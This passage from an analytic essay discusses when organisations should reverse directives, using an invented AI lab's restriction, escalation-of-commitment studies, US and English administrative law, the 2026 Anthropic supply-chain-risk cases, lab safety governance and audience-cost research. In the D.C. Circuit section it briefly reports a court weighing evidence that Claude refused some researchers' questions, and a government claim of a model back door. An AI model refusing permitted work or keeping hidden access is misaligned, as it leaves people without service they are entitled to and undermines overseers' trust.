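The lab changes course six times in ten days with one threshold, but only twice with two. The second threshold keeps the restriction in force for seven days instead of three, and at 4 units a day the four extra days add 16 units of loss. It also avoids four changes, so the lab does better with two thresholds if each change causes a loss of more than 4 units, even before counting any harm prevented on the extra days.

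Each change takes engineers' time, can break customers' software, and makes the next announcement harder to believe. Pindyck (1990) explains in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that firms are especially sensitive to risk when they can't get their money back, so stable and credible policy encourages them to invest. A customer deciding whether to rebuild its software around a model is in the same position.

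The gap should be wide when the estimates are noisy and changes are disruptive, and narrow when each day of restriction does a lot of harm. On day 8 a customer could fairly say that a *p* of 5% would never have led the lab to impose the restriction. The lab's answer is that lifting it at 5% makes another change next week too likely. That answer works only for small changes in *p*. If somebody had shown on day 3 that the original report was a hoax, *p* would have dropped below 4% at once and the restriction should have ended that day.

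### Persisting with one's own decision

All of this assumes honest estimates, and the person who issued the directive may not be the best one to make them. Psychologists call the tendency to put more into a failing course of action, especially one's own, "escalation of commitment."

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play a company's head of finance. Some chose which of two product lines would get extra money, and others were told that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of good or bad results and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail put the most into the chosen line. When the results were good, the amount didn't depend on who had made the first choice.

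Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the scenario to Polish speakers and analysed 365 answers. Participants put more money into products that were doing well, and it made practically no difference who had made the first choice. The sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, but participants answered online and nobody checked that they had understood the task. Unlike Staw's students, they also didn't have to justify their first choice in writing, and doing so may be part of why people stick to a decision. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was registered in advance, partly supported Staw's findings.

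Experiments give clearer evidence of a wider tendency to continue with something because money has already been spent on it. A meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes found this tendency, although its strength depended on the type of decision. Meta-analyses can overstate effects if journals favour positive findings, so a lab should take simple precautions against escalation without treating it as an established fact about its staff.

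These experiments also concern money in imaginary companies. A safety order differs in one important way, because there are two decisions that someone might be reluctant to reverse. The executive who launched a model may be slow to withdraw it, and the head of safety who withdrew it may be slow to bring it back.

People may also persist because others reward them for it. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found that observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had stuck with a failing course.

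### Whether a new reviewer helps

The usual remedy is to give the later decision to somebody else. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support. A 2022 replication testing whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation had a mixed result, according to FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, cite two more experiments, with 208 participants in total, in which people persisted most with goals they had set themselves and least with goals they had inherited.

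A new reviewer can be too close to the previous decision-maker. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (2009), Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky told 55 students about a man who had put $5 million into a division that then did badly. They asked some students to imagine his thoughts and feelings, and the others to stay objective. The students then had $10 million to divide, and those who had taken his perspective gave his division more. The difference between the groups' averages was 0.58 standard deviations (*d*), which researchers usually call a medium effect. An experiment with 54 students about a disappointing employee found a difference of 0.59. In another, with 33 economics students, those who wrote about a time they had worked with others later invested more than those who wrote about working alone (*d* = 0.96).

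These samples are small, and effects from small samples often shrink in replications. Gunia and colleagues also compared one kind of successor with another and didn't include people reviewing their own decisions, so the results can't show that a sympathetic successor is as bad as the original decision-maker.

A reviewer can also start with a preference. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) reports two experiments in which people who had made the first decision persisted because they liked the chosen option more. People who liked the same option but had not made the decision persisted just as much. Having the deputy who argued for Friday's restriction review it on Monday, instead of the person who issued it, therefore achieves little.

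More information may not correct the bias either. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found in three experiments that people responsible for a failing decision looked for information fairly but interpreted it in favour of carrying on. It therefore helps to decide what a result will mean before anyone sees it. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies. One of the three most effective was to set a minimum target in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed it. Judging people on how they decided, rather than on the outcome, also did well. But FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that a replication of the work on accountability failed, even though it followed the original materials closely.

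A sensible reviewer for the invented lab is therefore someone who neither issued the order nor argued for it, and who writes down an estimate of *p* before hearing the head of safety's. If it takes two days to bring the reviewer up to date, the lab loses 8 units in the pause example, so the original issuer may as well decide alone when a restriction does little harm and is easily repaired.

### Reversing under pressure

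People can also give up a sound directive too early. By Sunday the head of safety may have heard from twenty angry customers, an investor and the chief executive, none of whom knows anything new about the attack code.

Pressure sometimes carries information, and the five steps show where it belongs in the decision. A hospital that reports it can no longer check its software gives the lab a reason to raise its estimate of the daily cost. Nineteen more messages with the same complaint may show how many customers the restriction affects, but they are not evidence about the danger. In the pause example, with *p* at 10%, testing first is better unless a day costs more than 6 units. People who want the lab to resume at once should therefore have to show that a day costs more than 6 units rather than 4, that the danger is less likely than 10%, or that the test is worse than the lab thought. The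 open letter about Fable 5 partly met that standard because its point about other models was evidence about the harm the order prevented, regardless of how many people signed it.

A recent mistake can influence a later decision about a different project. Nickel and colleagues asked 126 innovation managers to imagine that they had just misjudged a brake sensor. Some were told they had recommended launching it and it had flopped, and others that they had advised against it and a competitor had succeeded with a similar product. They then judged a new airbag sensor that had missed every one of its targets. Managers who had wrongly advised against the brake sensor were more willing to keep funding the airbag sensor than those who had wrongly recommended it, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was fairly small (Cohen's *f*² = 0.033), and because the study had no group without an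 earlier mistake, it can't show which of the two failures changed the managers' willingness to continue.

A lab will probably find it harder to withdraw a dangerous model after a needless withdrawal, and harder to restore a safe one after a bad release. But the earlier error isn't evidence about the current model unless it came from the same test or team.

A lab can be right to reverse an order without new evidence if it made an arithmetic mistake, misread a report it already had, or lacked the authority to issue the order. It should then say which mistake it made. If nobody can name a mistake, and the estimates of *p*, the daily cost, the possible loss and the quality of the test have not changed between Friday and Sunday, the decision should stand.

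## Who may reverse a directive, and what reasons they owe

Whoever may issue an order may usually withdraw it. Under the British *Interpretation Act 1978*, a power to make regulations includes a power to revoke or amend them, in the same manner and under the same conditions. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the US Supreme Court similarly read federal law as requiring agencies to use the same procedure to repeal a rule as to issue it. By that logic, the invented lab's head of safety could lift on Monday the restriction she imposed on Friday, as long as she again used a change request.

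Some decisions, however, are final once made. President Adams signed William Marbury's commission as a justice of the peace in 1801, but nobody had delivered it when Jefferson took office. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), Chief Justice Marshall held that the appointment was complete and that Jefferson could not revoke it, because the law gave Marbury a five-year term. Congress can also replace the usual way of reversing a decision with another procedure. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, held that the Food and Drug Administration could not simply take back its clearance of a knee implant, because Congress had set a separate procedure for reclassifying devices.

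An issuer may also owe compensation to those who relied on its promises, even when the reversal is valid. In the 1980s, US regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court left the new law in force but held the government liable for breaking its contracts.

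Finally, a superior can take back the power to reverse a directive. If the invented lab's chief executive reserves the decision to himself on Saturday, the head of safety can no longer lift the restriction on Monday. The chief executive should make this change openly. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the attorney general's regulation giving a special prosecutor independence bound the executive branch while it remained in force. A chief executive who has adopted a rule giving the decision to the head of safety should likewise amend the rule before overruling her.

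### Explaining a change of course

An American agency that has the power to reverse itself must still explain why. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and the Supreme Court has worked out over four decades what this means for an agency that reverses a decision.

In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration scrapped a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers had mostly chosen detachable belts, and the agency doubted that enough people would leave them attached. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this reason did not support the decision. If detachable belts were useless, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not discussed doing so. The Court also refused to review the withdrawal of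 a rule as lightly as a decision not to make one, which courts review much less strictly.

However, a change needs no stronger case than an original decision. After tolerating isolated swear words on television for years, the Federal Communications Commission began to treat them as indecent. The Supreme Court accepted the change by five votes to four in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). An agency has to show that it knows it is changing course, so it can't quietly ignore a rule that is still on the books. It also needs good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It owes a fuller explanation if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. In 2012 the Court set aside the Commission's findings against the broadcasters on a different ground, because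 they had not had fair notice of the new policy when the programmes aired.

Reliance was central to *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended DACA, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work there. Nobody disputed that the department could end it. But the acting secretary, who relied on the attorney general's view that the programme was illegal, had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while dropping the other benefits, or what people had built on the programme, such as degrees, careers and businesses. The Court held that the department had to weigh these interests, though they did not have to prevail. Nine months after the decision to end DACA, a new secretary offered further reasons for it, which the Court refused to count because nobody had given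 them at the time. To rely on new reasons, she would have had to make a new decision.

The duty to explain applies only if there was an earlier position to depart from. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), makers of flavoured e-cigarettes complained that the Food and Drug Administration had rejected their products for lacking evidence it had never told them to supply. The Court unanimously found the rejections consistent enough with the agency's guidance on most of the disputed points. On another, the agency had said the companies' marketing plans were critical but then did not read them. The agency argued that this made no difference, and the Court sent that issue back to the lower court. An agency that speaks vaguely at first therefore has less to explain later, and a lab could exploit vague wording in the same way.

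The Act binds agencies and not private companies, so the head of safety owes her customers no such explanation. If she wanted to meet the standard anyway, Monday's order might read:

> I am ending the limit I set on Friday, which restricted the coding tools to vetted customers because others were getting working attack code. The new filter stopped all 400 attack requests that we replayed on Sunday. I considered keeping the limit for new accounts, but the filter treats them like any other account. Eleven customers have moved work to vetted accounts since Friday, and those accounts stay open until the end of the month.

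It takes five sentences, and a customer who disagrees can see which one to attack.

### Weaker duties for export controls, stronger ones in England

Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's chapter on judicial review and from its requirement to consult the public on new rules (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A company that received a letter like the one about Fable 5 therefore could not ask a court to annul it as arbitrary or badly explained.

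It could still argue that the order violated the Constitution or went beyond what Congress allowed, but the second argument rarely works. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese yarn maker challenged its listing on an export blacklist. The D.C. Circuit required the company to show that the Commerce Department had violated a clear and specific statutory command, and refused to suspend the listing. The June 2026 order was therefore subject to one of the least demanding forms of judicial review in American law.

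English courts can go further than American ones and make a public body keep its promise. A health authority promised Pamela Coughlan and other severely disabled patients a home for life at Mardon House, then decided to close it. In *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal found no public interest strong enough to justify breaking the promise and ruled the closure unlawful. An American court would more likely have asked whether the authority had considered the patients' reliance on the promise and given reasons for its decision.

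This protection, known as legitimate expectation, requires a clear promise or a settled practice, and national security can override it. In the GCHQ case (1984), the House of Lords accepted that staff at the British signals intelligence agency could normally expect consultation before the government banned their unions. It let the ban stand because consulting them might have provoked strikes. But the judges wanted evidence that national security was the government's actual reason. The same question was the main issue when Anthropic sued the Pentagon.

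### Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and negotiations broke down. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

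On 3 March he formalised the designation under two statutes, which is why there are two court cases, according to the law firm Jones Walker. The first statute, section 3252 of title 10, protects national security systems. Anthropic challenged its use, and the two February directives, before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

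Lin blocked the February directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. She wrote that if officials worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) required the government to report by 6 April how it had complied. She wrote that the order "restores the status quo", meaning the legal position before the directives. The Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means.

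On 27 August Lin made the block permanent in a 59-page ruling. Her findings fit the Supreme Court's test for a change of position fairly well. The government clearly knew it was changing course, since Trump and Hegseth announced the break in public, but its reasons were much weaker. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the government argued that Anthropic might keep a back door into Claude after installation, and that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" meant officials could not trust it. Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into models in national security systems, and she found nothing linking criticism of the government to a willingness to sabotage a product.

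Officials had not acted as if they feared sabotage, either. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Michael, who wrote the only analysis behind the designation, emailed Amodei the day after it became final to say that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract, according to Mondaq, which republishes law firms' commentary.

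The government also gave more weight to its own reliance on Claude than to its contractors' reliance. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months while contractors lost it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Officials had thus recognised that removing Claude quickly would be disruptive, but they gave the extra time mainly to the Pentagon.

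Officials had produced nearly all of the record within two days. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Lin called the justification "slim" and, in the newspaper's paraphrase, mostly fabricated after the fact. Anthropic had received no notice and no chance to respond. Lin thought this mattered because the risk assessment was based on a basic misunderstanding of the technology that the company could easily have corrected.

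On the First Amendment, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In its own memorandum, the department cited the company's contact with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic, so that part of his directive would have failed even if he had good reasons for it.

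Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. On the claim against other agencies, she ruled for Anthropic on eight and for the government on five, because she found no final decision to review at those five. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a serious reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to make a company that sells aircraft parts to the Pentagon stop using Claude in its accounts department.

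### The D.C. Circuit reaches the opposite result

The FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during a war with Iran. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Part of the difference lies in the statutes. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. According to the law firm commentary in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, FASCSA covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority concluded that FASCSA requires no malicious intent, while the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read it as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit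 Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted evidence that Claude had refused some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

The courts also disagreed about the facts, so different wording can't explain everything. Lin found retaliation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Both courts also considered that nobody can fully predict what a large AI model will do. At the hearing in May, two of the appeals judges treated this as a reason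 to allow the designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Lin said Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Her argument is stronger, since the models replacing Claude at the Pentagon are black boxes too. Anthropic's reserved right to refuse certain uses distinguishes it better than unpredictability does.

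The courts also disagreed about procedure. FASCSA normally requires notice before exclusion, and the Pentagon skipped it. The majority considered this harmless because Anthropic responded later and its answers changed nothing. But Hegseth had publicly announced his decision by then, and people who have done that tend to interpret new information as support for continuing. He might have been more open to a reply before he decided.

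Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court has overturned three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

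### The Pentagon leaves anyway

Anthropic won the March injunction but did not regain the Pentagon as a customer. Michael said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers. In late July, a government lawyer said the department was still winding down its use of Anthropic's products and meant to finish by 30 September, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label*. By early October, the department said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

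None of this necessarily violated Lin's order, which had left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers. The FASCSA designation also gave the Pentagon separate grounds for excluding Anthropic. A company that gets an order annulled should therefore check whether a second order supports the same restriction.

The Pentagon was also late in carrying out the original directive, for which Hegseth had set a deadline of late August. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude a week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Claude was built into Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and was hard to remove.

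Contractors had certified that they did not use Claude and had rebuilt their software around other models. After the August ruling they no longer had to avoid Anthropic under section 3252, but Mondaq advised them to consider the cost of switching back and any commitments to their new suppliers. Staying with the replacement was probably cheaper for many of them.

### Who can stop or restore a model inside a lab

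No statute like the Administrative Procedure Act governs decisions inside a lab. The power to reverse a directive comes from company documents, which cover approving a launch in more detail than ending a halt.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership decides and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

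Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a listed level of dangerous capability cannot go into general release until a corporate governance body approves the written case for its safety. The body can therefore stop a launch by withholding approval.

Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve deployments that depended on stronger safeguards, and to inform the board. The company has since rewritten that policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders without shares, can choose a majority of the directors but has no direct power over a model. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including the research organisation METR, "employee-like access" to its models, according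 to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This access helps evaluators find problems but gives them no authority to stop anything.

Where the documents don't cover restoring a model, the usual rule applies. If OpenAI's leadership holds back a model, leadership can release it. If the board committee halts it, leadership should not be able to restore it alone. The rule would also let an engineer who rolls back a model restore it an hour later, on the same authority and without telling anyone, which few labs would want. A lab that wants somebody else to approve the restoration has to put that in writing.

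### OpenAI's board, November 2023

Formal power may also have little effect if the people needed to carry out a decision refuse. On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the authority to do this, but it gave Altman no warning and told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only shortly before the announcement.

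By Monday the company had its second interim chief executive, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed it. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for a new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety. OpenAI did not publish the full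 report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against it.

The employees had no vote, but the board could not run a lab without them. They also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. A board that had considered who was relying on Altman's position would have expected some of this. It might still have dismissed him, but with reasons ready and the main investor informed. The episode is weaker evidence about orders to halt a model, since staff may feel less loyal to a product than to a chief executive, and a halt threatens fewer people's savings.

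### Proposals for a legal power to block releases

Governments could put the power to halt a model into law instead of leaving it to companies. The European Union has done so in part through Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The June 2026 executive order instead kept testing voluntary.

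Johnson reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed something closer to a power to pause. He announced that Anthropic was delaying its newest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards. For the industry, he suggested either limiting the computing power used for AI research or blocking the training and deployment of new models until matching safeguards exist. He preferred the second option because it rewards companies for building safer technology. New legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

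Supporters can point out that a company that stops alone loses customers to competitors that don't. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, since a general pause would also slow its rivals, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. But American law would not bind Chinese labs, and a long American pause could give them time to catch up. Testing requirements might also burden small companies more than Anthropic or OpenAI.

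Another objection is that an official who can halt any model could use that power to punish a company for criticising the government, as Lin found had happened to Anthropic in 2026. Clear criteria, notice and a written record would make this harder, though the Pentagon skipped FASCSA's notice requirement and still won in the D.C. Circuit. Requiring all of this before every halt would also be too slow when a model is doing damage. Congress could let the centre halt a model for a few days, then require it to publish reasons, hear the company and either renew the order or let it lapse.

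Much would depend on which courts could review the order and on what grounds. If Congress placed the new power under the Export Control Reform Act, a company could not challenge a pause as arbitrary. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the company could bring that challenge, and the centre would have to defend each order on the reasons it gave at the time.

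## What a reversal costs in credibility

Reversing a restriction can damage a lab's credibility: people may believe it less afterwards and take its next order less seriously, even if it had the authority to lift the restriction and explained itself well. In the invented lab's case, the cloud company that resells the model spent Friday evening applying the head of safety's restriction, then removed it on Monday. When she sends a similar order a month later, the company may decide that it can wait until morning.

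The closest research concerns presidents and prime ministers who threaten to use force and then don't. Political scientists have argued for three decades about whether voters punish them, and how much.

### Why punishment makes a threat believable

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can at any moment attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs "audience costs", or punishment by the people watching, and these costs grow as the public confrontation goes on.

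Suppose a government would lose 3 units by giving up a disputed island and 5 by fighting for it. It will give up the island, and a rival who knows these numbers can ignore its threats. Now suppose the president promises on television to fight, and voters would punish a retreat with a further loss of 4 units. The government would then lose 7 units by retreating and still only 5 by fighting, so the rival has to take the threat seriously and may withdraw, in which case the president avoids the voters' punishment.

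The threat is also some evidence that the leader will fight, because a leader who does not intend to fight has more to fear from being caught bluffing. But both sides can commit themselves this way and end up in a war over something neither thought worth fighting for.

On this theory, a lab should want its reversals to carry some penalty. If it threatens to cut off any reseller that ignores a safety restriction, resellers believe the threat partly because backing down would embarrass the lab. A published promise to pause training could work the same way, although competition makes such promises hard to keep.

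The theory is hard to test against history because leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid making threats they might have to drop, so the largest costs rarely appear in the record. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco tried to get around this by modeling how crises escalate and finding the audience costs that best reproduced real disputes. Their estimates cover 125 countries but depend on how accurately the model describes leaders' thinking. Many other researchers have used surveys instead.

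### The survey experiments

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran experiments within opinion surveys. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In some versions the president said the United States would stay out, and in others he threatened to send troops but did not send them. Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and power, and the American interests at stake, in case one of these explained the result.

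In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) found that approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president had made a threat and dropped it, and 72% of respondents said they disapproved because he had said one thing and done another. The penalty also rose with the level of escalation, which Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* was because it was larger when the president backed down after fighting had started. They saw no evidence in Tomz's results that a president could increase the penalty with a show of force before any fighting.

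Levy and colleagues extended the experiment to presidents who break a promise to stay out. In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon site where people do small online tasks for pay. The sample was younger, more male and better educated than the US population. Each person read one of six versions, with about 370 people per version.

| What the president said | What the president did | New information? | Approval |
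|---|---|---|---|
| We will stay out | Stayed out | – | 51% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | None mentioned | 29% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Stayed out | Yes | 65% |
| We will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | – | 53% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | None mentioned | 41% |
| We will stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% |

Dropping a threat without explanation lowered support for a president by 22 points compared with staying out from the start. Breaking a promise to stay out lowered it by 12 points compared with carrying out a threat. When new information explained the reversal, the 12-point loss nearly disappeared, and presidents who dropped a threat had 14 points more support than those who had never made one.

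Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) introduced the new-information test in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*. Levy and colleagues report that, in that study, 39% approved of a president who dropped a threat after citing new information, compared with 33% for one who had never got involved, a difference that was not statistically significant. New information therefore seems to remove the punishment for backing down, but the evidence for a reward comes mainly from one study.

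The "new information" in both studies combined two claims, that the president had learned involvement was not in the American interest and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues tested them separately in a smaller follow-up survey. Each reduced the penalty for inconsistency, and the president's new intelligence reduced it slightly more than the experts' agreement did.

Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran their experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and named the president as Donald Trump or Barack Obama. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for backing down. Either president could reduce the punishment by saying that backing down was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

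The most recent test is *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, a 2021 replication of the Levy experiment that has not been peer reviewed. It again found an audience cost for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out. A lab that releases a model it had promised to hold back is like a president who breaks a promise to stay out, so the survey evidence that it will lose credibility is weak. A lab that promised to pause if a model failed a test, and then carries on after a failure, is more like a president who drops a threat.

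These figures measure approval, which isn't quite credibility. A customer may be annoyed with a lab and still believe its next announcement, or welcome a reversal and conclude that the lab's deadlines are negotiable. Levy and colleagues did ask whether other countries would believe the president's future threats and promises, and worries about this were an important reason people disapproved of inconsistency.

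### What people dislike about a reversal

The usual experiment compares a president who never made a threat with one who made a threat and backed down. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, noticed that this mixes two complaints, since some people dislike the inconsistency and others dislike the threat itself. They designed an experiment to separate the two and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the political penalty for backing down varies considerably with who the leader's supporters are.

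In the Levy figures, a president who threatened force and used it had 53% approval, against 51% for one who stayed out, which roughly suggests that people on average hardly minded the threat. But the average could hide pacifists who hated the threat and hawks who loved it. If so, the threat would affect a president's approval very differently when most of their supporters were in one group.

Audiences may have a third complaint, that the leader is incompetent. Someone who reads that the president backed down will probably assume that the invader won, and may be punishing the defeat. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, Nomikos and Sambanis tried to separate this from the rest and found that perceived incompetence accounted for most of the cost. In their 2019 summary for Duck of Minerva, *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, they argue that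 existing research overestimates audience costs. Levy and colleagues had found only a limited role for competence, so the question remains open.

A lab should find out what customers are complaining about. If customers of the invented lab are angry that Friday's restriction lasted only until Monday, explaining why the head of safety lifted it may satisfy them. If they think she should never have imposed it, that explanation won't help, but a narrower order next time would. If they think the lab can't control its own model, they will want evidence that the new filter works.

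### The case that the cost is small

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders whose publics had punished them for empty threats. They looked most closely at the Cuban missile crisis, the war between China and India, the Iran hostage crisis and the 1956 Suez crisis, and found hardly any evidence of such punishment. In the crises they studied, no public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it.

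One reason is that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to break. They warn of "grave consequences" without saying when, where or how they will respond. If they do retreat, they can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they meant, that a boycott has already carried out the threat, or that the response will come later.

People also care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what a leader said earlier. The Reagan administration backed away from a threat to Nicaragua after realising that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Snyder and Borghard would expect the public to feel relieved in such a case. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the damage from a broken threat because they draw respondents' attention to it, whereas the news may barely mention it.

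Leaders may go unpunished because they fear punishment and word their threats to avoid it. Snyder and Borghard reply that some leaders do fail to carry out clear threats, and that we can look at what happened to them. Their reply is fair for the crises they studied, but they studied only a few.

Reversals by AI labs are probably closer to those in Tomz's surveys than most presidents' reversals are, because the inconsistency is about as visible as it was to his respondents. A lab's safety policy can run to many pages and specify which test results will stop a release. When the lab changes the policy, researchers and journalists can compare the old and new versions.

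### Health advice during the pandemic

Health agencies also change their advice, and did so often in 2020. In February the US Surgeon General told people to stop buying masks, but on 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended cloth face coverings because people without symptoms were spreading the coronavirus. In polls by KFF, a health policy organisation, the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for reliable information about the virus fell from 83% in April to 67% in September.

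The mask reversal may not explain the change, because most of its effect should already have shown up in April, and politicians spent those months fighting over the agency. The polls can't separate the effect of the reversal from the effect of that fight.

*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports a set of survey experiments about COVID-19 forecasts. Forecasts that played down their own uncertainty won more support at first, but later reversals in the projections could cancel that gain or reduce support further. A lab takes the same risk when it calls a model "safe" but means "safe on the tests we have run so far".

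### When an explanation helps

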